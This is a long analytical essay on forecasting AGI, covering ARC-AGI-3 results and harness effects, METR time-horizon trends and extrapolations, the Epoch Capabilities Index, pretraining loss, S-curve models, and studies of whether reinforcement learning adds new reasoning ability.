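The two columns differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, the developer's software preserves the model's full internal reasoning and compresses it when it gets long. These two changes alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

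Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, counts the gap against OpenAI's claims. A harness is the software around a model. The criticism would be persuasive if that software contained hints about the games, but keeping a record of one's reasoning is useful for almost any long task, and people who play the games remember why they made their last move. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but that he found this acceptable if companies report the settings and the cost. In any case, Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% without this help.

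Some other harnesses do contain a lot of human thought about the test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far and plan with it. The unchanged models reached 99% on the public games, though the researchers used a second model to replay games that had gone badly and kept the better score. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent software took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The foundation had already found that such gains can be very uneven. With a harness Duke University researchers had developed on three of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

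### Ability or preparation

A high score could come from general ability or from practice on puzzles of the same kind. The foundation thinks practice helped with the first two versions, and cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. The ARC-AGI files represent colours as digits. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Its training evidently included a good deal of ARC-AGI data.

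Hidden puzzles offer limited protection against this. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of new puzzles in the same style, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The hidden puzzles then resemble puzzles in the training data, even though none has leaked. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised the scores.

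Very small systems also do well on these puzzles, which is another reason for caution. A network with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by training on one puzzle at a time. A network with 7 million parameters reached 45%. In 2026 a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the previous year's winning score, though on a different set of puzzles. None of these systems can do anything else, so a machine can solve a fair share of these puzzles without general reasoning, just as it can play chess without it.

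For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation changed the balance between public and hidden games, publishing 25 and keeping 110 hidden. It gave the hidden games different mechanics so that practice on copies of the public ones would help less. A gain on the hidden games is therefore better evidence of general ability than the same gain on ARC-AGI-2. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because from March onwards any company could build its own collection of wordless games with unknown rules, and outsiders can't see what a model was trained on.

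The contest entries don't resolve the matter either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an openly available LLM that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. The agents never trained on the test games, and during play they kept files of confirmed rules and discarded guesses, much as a careful person would. But some of the submitted versions had extra reinforcement learning, and Frieder attributes the results to many separate design and training choices, made by someone who knew what the test was. By contrast, Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest, told ARC Prize that its gains at an earlier stage came from better underlying models and from letting them see images, and that hand-crafted tools had made things worse.

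The best models' behavior during the games is perhaps more telling than their scores. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is hard to describe as looking up a stored solution, since the rules of the hidden games weren't available.

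Solving the games is easier to describe as combining familiar ideas than as forming new ones. The games draw on a short list of concepts, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals, and any LLM has all of them before it starts. Success shows that a model can discover which of these concepts apply and how they fit together. Benson-Tilsen doubts whether models can form concepts they don't already have, and the games weren't designed to test that. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, will target tasks that require new ideas, which its designers call the invention gap.

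The scores also leave out most of the denominator in Chollet's definition, because they count actions within a game but not the experience a model had in training, which is vastly more than any person's. By a rough comparison, Astra also cost much more than the human testers. Its run in the standard setup cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while the foundation paid its testers at most about $21 a game.

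### Marcus's argument from distribution shift

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known case that results like these rule out early AGI. His autumn 2025 essay, which begins "Game over", says that AGI is not imminent and that LLMs are not the main route to it. Marcus has maintained for nearly thirty years that neural networks break down under distribution shift, when the problems they face differ from those they trained on. He took the Apple paper as confirmation that reasoning models still do, and cited researchers at Arizona State University who had "quickly extended this finding".

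He also cited a disappointing GPT-5, support from the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton, and the view of Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, that AGI was a decade away. He wrote that anyone who thought the current paradigm was close to AGI was delusional.

The argument has three premises. The first is that LLMs fail on problems that differ enough from their training data. The second, which few people dispute, is that AGI has to handle such problems. The third is that the failure comes from the kind of system LLMs are, so more training won't fix it. The 2025 evidence for the first premise was weaker than it looked. Part of the Apple result came from unsolvable puzzles and accumulated small errors. The Arizona State researchers had trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks, so their results don't show how a model behaves after training on most of what people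 have written.

The third premise makes this an argument about timelines, and the newer scores count against it most directly. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 were designed to differ from anything public, yet models of the same broad kind went from 0.5% to 81.2% on the standard setup in under nine months. That shouldn't have happened if distribution shift were a fixed barrier for these systems. In 2025, Marcus's evidence also included an inflated claim about AI and mathematics, but AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

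Marcus can say that training on similar games brought the test back inside the training distribution, and nobody outside the companies can show that it didn't. But he would then need to name in advance a new test that would stay outside it. He can also point to the successful systems that write a game's rules as a program and then plan with it. These look rather like the hybrids he has long recommended, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. On this reading he was right about what pure LLMs lack, but that does little to support his timeline, because LLMs turned out to be able to write the symbolic part themselves.

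Chollet and colleagues offered a more careful version of the argument in January 2026. They granted that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, but held that it extends only to fields where the model already has enough knowledge and its answers can be checked automatically. They argued that people can reason well beyond what they know. They wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to transform a field remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction". The ARC-AGI-3 scores weaken the claim about knowledge, at least for small artificial worlds. They barely test the claim about automatic checks, since a win in a game can also be checked automatically.

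### From a failed test to a date

Even a clean failure is hard to turn into a forecast. A model's failures need to be compared with people's failures on the same items. The foundation would keep an ARC-AGI-3 game even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed, and nobody concludes that those people lack general reasoning. A failure is stronger evidence when people with the model's other abilities wouldn't make it, such as misreading a simple picture after proving a theorem. *Humanity's First Exam* found that models still fail in this way.

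AI scores low on each new version of ARC-AGI at first because the designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A low first score is therefore weak evidence that the tested ability is far off. Scores on the first version stayed low for about five years, but scores on the second went from under 5% to over 50% in roughly nine months. The third version tests whether AI can explore an unknown environment. Scores on it went from under 1% in March 2026 to over 80% before the year ended, so the low first scores did not mean this ability was far off.

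We can't date AGI from the quick defeats either. Each one shows that an ability was closer than it looked, but not how many others are missing. Chollet's criterion is that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. We should therefore watch the supply of such tasks, which may be running out for puzzles. The next version targets invention, which most people seldom do on demand, so the foundation may struggle to find inventive tasks that ordinary people can solve in a few minutes and models can't. If it succeeds, the sceptics will have a much better test of the ability they think is missing than any of the 2025 results.

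## Extending capability trends into the future

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to over 80% within nine months. Many forecasters extrapolate from gains like this one and conclude that AGI is a few years away. They have to assume that success will spread to abilities the benchmarks don't yet cover, and they seldom explain why it should.

### The missing premise

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tried in 2025 to write out what confident forecasters seemed to be saying:

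1. AI systems now perform lots of tasks that they couldn't perform before.
2. They may do much worse on truly novel or creative tasks.
3. Current research will very soon produce systems that succeed on novel tasks too, because success has been spreading.

The conclusion needs another premise, and Benson-Tilsen wasn't sure which one people had in mind. They might think that AI has already been succeeding at increasingly novel tasks and will continue to, or that AI doesn't need creativity because it can help human researchers invent a creative successor. Or they might think that current systems already have some creativity. The first is the trend argument itself, and Benson-Tilsen demanded a justification for the induction. A long record of success on well-documented tasks is mostly evidence about well-documented tasks. To support the conclusion, the record would have to show success on tasks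 of increasing novelty, which is different from increasing difficulty.

Demski first answered that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. He roughly graded GPT-1 (2018) as writing like an elementary-school pupil, GPT-2 (2019) like a middle-school pupil and GPT-3 (2020) like a high-school pupil. He put GPT-4 (2023) at undergraduate level and Claude 3 Opus (2024) at graduate level, both in every subject at once. If this continued, models would soon pass the best humans in every field. Demski admitted that the grades leave out a lot, since GPT-4 scored very well on school maths exams but still made elementary arithmetic mistakes.

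Benson-Tilsen replied that models learn mainly from human-written text, so it would be no coincidence if their progress halted somewhere in the human range. Demski agreed that this invalidates the argument as he had stated it. Demski's grades also measure difficulty for people. A graduate textbook is harder than a school one, but both may be familiar material for a model trained on them.

He still expects progress to continue, because AI companies have changed their methods when the old ones fell short, and because training on automatically checked answers doesn't depend on human solutions. He wrote that most apparent exponentials turn out to be S-curves (sigmoids), but that so far "new sigmoids keep happening".

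### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more careful measure of progress than school grades, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that come with full instructions and that a program can score. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they can, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified notation, the curve is

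*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* ÷ 4^(1/*β*), so if *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take METR's human contractors, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster. The contractors start with no knowledge of the project, like new hires or freelancers, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do a day and a half of an employee's work.

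In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a February 2026 analysis, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of compute spending.

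By then the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's account of the update, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

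The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger contractors on the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time too. METR's choice of curve also makes some difference. METR (2026) calculated in March that capping tasks at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10–15%.

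Doublings of AI time horizons may not all be equally hard. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Because part of the early growth was easy, the steady growth since then is more impressive.

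### One extrapolation

Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and continues to double at a fixed rate. A working year of 2,000 hours is about 167 times as long, so reaching it would take about 7.4 doublings.

| 50% horizon | Doubling every 210 days | Doubling every 135 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2028 | July 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | May 2030 | October 2028 |

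The choice of doubling time moves the working-year milestone by a year and a half, and the uncertain starting point moves it by almost as much. With a 135-day doubling time, a starting point anywhere between 5.3 and 66 hours puts the milestone between December 2027 and April 2029.

These dates apply only to tasks like METR's. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but starting from very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon in some field is a thousandth of its horizon in software, that field is ten doublings behind. That is a lag of 3.7 years at the faster rate or 5.7 years at the slower one, if the trend holds there too.

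### Two explanations for one curve

The view that models mostly gain learned patterns can explain the whole curve. Suppose a model works through a task by chaining familiar procedures, and makes fatal errors at a constant rate of *λ* per hour of task length. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is e^(−*λt*), and its 50% horizon is 0.69 ÷ *λ*. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and developers can do this repeatedly by finding the most common failures in each model and training the next one on similar cases. The horizon would then grow exponentially for years, even if models got no better at problems unlike those they had practised.

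The other explanation is that models are learning to plan, notice when something has gone wrong, and try another approach. METR's long tasks seem to need these skills. METR excludes jobs that split into independent pieces, such as a thousand one-hour maths problems, and describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem. The trend also weakens one part of Benson-Tilsen's case. He thought LLMs looked good because people judge them on tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples, but METR's tasks are no longer short.

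These tasks are still easy to score, though, and models do worse on tasks that are harder to score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

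METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, contain a more direct clue. In six attempts at each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. Random slips over a long job can't explain this split, so GPT-5 evidently had the abilities that only some of the tasks required. This fits a stock of learned procedures better than a single general skill that runs out at about two hours. But it's only moderate evidence, because a human programmer tested on other people's specialities might well show the same split.

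### Why growth could be faster than exponential

If a model can correct its own errors, improvements can have increasing returns. Suppose a model makes on average one serious error per hour of task length but catches and repairs a share *c* of them. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then 0.69 ÷ (1 − *c*) hours. That is 3.5 hours if it catches 80% of errors, 6.9 hours at 90% and 13.9 hours at 95%, and there is no limit if it catches every error.

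Suppose *c* rises by five percentage points every six months. The horizon first doubles as *c* goes from 80% to 90%, which takes a year. It doubles again in the next six months, and six months after that it is infinite. The horizon grows faster than exponentially even though the underlying skill improves at a constant rate. But *c* might not keep rising this steadily, because the last few kinds of error might be by far the hardest to catch. If each six months of work instead halved the share of uncaught errors, the horizon would grow exponentially.

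A model can have an infinite horizon when it is measured against people, because human success also falls with task length. If the model's success falls less steeply, it does better than people on every task beyond some length, so there is no longest task on which it matches them. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a defence of this reasoning, according to which the slope for Claude 4.5 had basically reached the human one. The defence also includes a warning that the slopes are noisy and that extrapolating the horizon itself is safer. METR's data up to March 2025 fitted an exponential much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, but that comparison predates most of the recent acceleration.

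The AI Futures Project considers this uncertainty a serious weakness of the method. It forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that it's unclear which time horizon corresponds to this, or whether any finite one does. A company's engineers have years of knowledge about its code and plans, so an AI might complete year-long tasks from a written specification and still be unable to replace them. But a shorter horizon might suffice if the company could divide the work into well-specified pieces. The forecasters also say that people disagree strongly about faster-than-exponential growth, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions.

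The forecasters now use two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers. All three measures gave similar arrival dates, which surprised the forecasters and somewhat encouraged them. This agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because each measure only sets the threshold for an Automated Coder within the same larger model.

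### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons are measured on one organisation's tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. This makes newer and older models comparable even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than before, around the time companies began training models to reason at length. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

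Epoch AI analysed four capability measures and found no acceleration on one of them, WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. If so, training improved the skills it targeted and did little for a closely related one, as the pattern-based reading predicts. But these restrictions also give a model little chance to test and fix its work, so a general improvement in correcting errors might not show up on this test either.

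A second acceleration appeared at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that the company's models have gained on this scale about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

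METR attributes much of the speed-up to AI's help with research, but there is a more mundane explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the index by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the industry's best score speeding up twice. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year or so after OpenAI did. If so, the 2025 break is a one-off gain from a known method and a poor basis for forecasting continued acceleration.

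### What a falling loss shows

The sharpest acceleration of 2026 is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's codebase that it had kept out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards better prediction as the main source of progress in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probability a model gives to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

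The steep line covers only nine months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI had little held-out text to test on and may not have corrected for a change in how models split text into tokens. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the drop but attributes it to OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026 and benefited almost at once from two years of delayed research and unused computing power. Such a catch-up would fade after a few models.

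A lower loss on files that a model never trained on can't come from memorising them, so the model must have learned something that carries over to new text. But the loss doesn't show what it learned. Suppose a model becomes 1% better at predicting every token, perhaps because it knows more about how programmers name things. Its loss falls by about 0.01. It would fall by the same amount if the model improved on only one token in 500, from a 0.5% chance of being right to 72%. Those rare tokens might be the ones where a programmer has to work out why the code fails. The same drop in average loss can therefore come from slightly better habits or from a large gain in reasoning at the few points that need it.

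Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, so anyone tracking only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

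The opposite happened in 2026, when the loss broke from its trend and broad capability measures did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The loss measures a single prediction, while a benchmark score also reflects what a model can do with thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the two needn't move together.

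Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied where pretraining's gains come from by training small models on every combination of recipes (model designs and training methods) and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. This fits the view that models mostly absorb what their text contains. However, the experiments used far less computing power than training a leading model takes, and they tested the models on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, which measure reasoning poorly.

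### The case for S-curves

Exponential growth and an S-curve look alike until the S-curve begins to bend. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that an S-curve fits METR's time-horizon data at least as well as an exponential. Using a single S-curve, they put the inflection point, where growth in hours stops speeding up and begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. The squared error in the horizon was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential. As they acknowledge, this comparison favors their curve. They fitted it to the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from one minute to two the same weight as a doubling from one hour to two.

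Later models soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be no more than about four and a half hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at about five hours and Opus 4.6 at about twelve. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but even the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is above that ceiling.

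Their second model is more interesting. It treats the horizon as a product of two abilities:

*horizon* = *γ*₁ × *base* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *reasoning*)

Base ability comes mainly from pretraining and reasoning ability from later training. Each follows its own S-curve, weighted by the constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂. Ge and colleagues prove that a simplified product of staggered S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last curve bends, because a new technology takes over as gains from an older one run out. Fitted to METR's data, the model puts the bend at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then levels off.

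The account of the past holds up rather well. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training. The forecast has done worse. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, although base ability was supposed to have flattened, and Raschka (2026) concludes that *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Overall progress hasn't levelled off either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 169 on the ECI in September and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, while the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. There is no sign so far of the predicted slowdown, although five months is a short test and the ECI isn't measured in hours.

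Ge and colleagues said they were offering a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast, and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep growth going. Demski's remark about sigmoids describes almost the same process. The two sides differ over whether to expect the next curve before it appears, and the equations can't be used to resolve this because the number of technologies is an input. A defender of the model could count the pretraining gains of 2026 as a new technology, or as the old one resuming after a delay. Counting them as a new technology saves the model, but it then can't be used to predict a slowdown until someone can say when new technologies will stop appearing.

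## Whether current training methods have a ceiling

An S-curve levels off when a method reaches a limit, so it would help to know what limits current training methods. In his 2025 exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski discussed three of these methods in the order companies adopted them. He thinks each one raised the ceiling on what a model can learn, and that the latest ceiling is far above human level. Benson-Tilsen doubts that models will get near it, because he thinks the training leaves out how people come up with ideas.

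### Demski's three ceilings

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, most of which people wrote. Demski first put the ceiling of pretraining at human level, then corrected this to whatever people can produce a lot of data for, by any means. The correction matters because some text is easier to write than to predict. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor the product. Such text is rare, though, and a model can predict most text well without abilities like this.

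Training on people's ratings has a higher ceiling, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. At best, the model becomes as good as people are at telling better answers from worse ones. In practice it falls short, because the second network, which stands in for the raters, learns only part of their judgement. Demski also notes that raters often work quickly and in poor conditions.

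When training uses automatic checks, its ceiling is whatever a program can test. A proof checker can verify a proof without being able to find it, so it can reward proofs that no person could have found. This is why Demski thinks such training can go far beyond human level. But this method directly trains only the tasks that have a check, and his argument depends on some of the improvement carrying over to other tasks.

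Benson-Tilsen asked what counts as a test. Demski had found that LLMs did badly when he discussed his new ideas in category theory with them. That was a test in the everyday sense, but no program could have scored the conversation.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks the first ceiling explains why progress has been so fast. Demski had compared AI to water rising against a dam, and said the water now looked fairly high. Benson-Tilsen added a second dam upstream, which held back everything a model can extract from human text. In this account, developers have now opened the upstream dam fully, so the recent rise is a poor guide to what comes next, although there may be other tributaries. The sharp fall in pretraining loss during 2026 suggests that the upstream dam was not yet fully open, at least at OpenAI.

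### Deductive and inductive closure

Human knowledge could limit even a model that reasons perfectly, since reasoning has to start from something. Demski argues that this limit would still leave a great deal of room. The deductive closure of human knowledge contains every theorem that follows from axioms mathematicians already accept, including those that nobody would otherwise find for a thousand years. The inductive closure, which adds generalisations from known cases, is even larger.

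A statement can be in the deductive closure and still be impractical to prove. If a proof takes twenty steps, with ten plausible moves at each, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. Mathematicians avoid trying them all because they have a sense of which moves are promising, and they invent concepts that turn many small steps into a single large one. Demski concedes that the mistakes he saw in LLMs' proofs make it doubtful whether anything like the models of 2025 could reach the deductive closure.

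Benson-Tilsen's objection that published work leaves out the false starts applies to nearly all mathematicians. He names George Pólya, Jacques Hadamard and Mikhail Gromov as exceptions. He thinks a full account of mathematical thinking would take centuries of work, because people can't observe most of what happens in their own minds. Training data therefore contains few of the small judgements people use to discard bad ideas, and he writes that "the discovery process isn't trained."

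Demski accepts that people's writing reveals little about how their minds work. He still expects that near-future models will be able to represent the important parts, and that their training data will contain enough of them. He identified this as a probable crux of the whole disagreement.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks offers a way around the gap in the data, because the model produces its own false starts and the check shows which attempts succeeded. If models find methods this way that they didn't have before, human writing doesn't need to contain those methods. But Benson-Tilsen's objection stands if models only learn to choose better among methods they picked up in pretraining. Since early 2025, researchers have been trying to find out which of these happens.

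### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Most of their studies use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* tries. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first on 40% of tries and the second on 1%. Afterwards, it solves the first on 90% of tries and never solves the second. Its average on a single try has risen from 20.5% to 45%. But if one success in several tries counts as solving a problem, the original model has the higher average from six tries onward. With 256 tries, it is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%, while the trained model can't average more than 50%.

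Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. In one training run, the share of training problems solved on one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell.

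On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could, and it gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, did expand the range of problems the model could solve.

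With hundreds of tries, a model can also reach a right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a try only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that reinforcement learning then helps at every *k*. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On one set of school-level problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it got right. Their programming results answer the objection better, because a wrong program seldom passes all its tests by luck, and the crossover appeared in those results too.

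Part of the decline at large *k* comes from training on problems the model can already solve. Developers often give the model eight tries at each problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that if it succeeds even once in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. More practice on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so lower its pass@256 on other problems. Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times in a row. During training, the model became able to solve some of these but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so a falling total doesn't show that it learned nothing new.

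Problems that a model always fails are also the hardest for it to learn from. A common training method scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using a stronger model as a teacher. In each round, the teacher wrote solutions to ten problems near the limit of the learner's ability and ten just beyond it, and the learner trained on these before returning to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. Since the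 new methods came partly from the teacher, this is weak evidence that models can discover methods by themselves.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes a better case for discovery. The researchers turned an old Flash game about sorting robots into programming puzzles in a language they had invented, so the language could not have been in any model's training data. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept any robot whose coloured tape contained a given sequence. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

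The researchers then gave the model partial credit for each test case its program passed, which still produced hardly any full solutions. When they went back to rewarding only full solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Nobody had shown the model how to solve such a puzzle. The same method failed completely on a harder family of puzzles. Sun and colleagues also cite an earlier study, ProRL, in which prolonged training expanded what a model could do on letter puzzles it had been poor at.

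In 2026, researchers mostly found that reinforcement learning produced small gains on single questions and larger ones on long tasks. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty released models with their starting models, which could already reason at length. Yang separated three sources of improvement: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong on all eight tries. The third added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the physics and maths sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled them or read the solutions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports similarly modest changes inside networks, concentrated in features related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovers about 80%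 of the gain.

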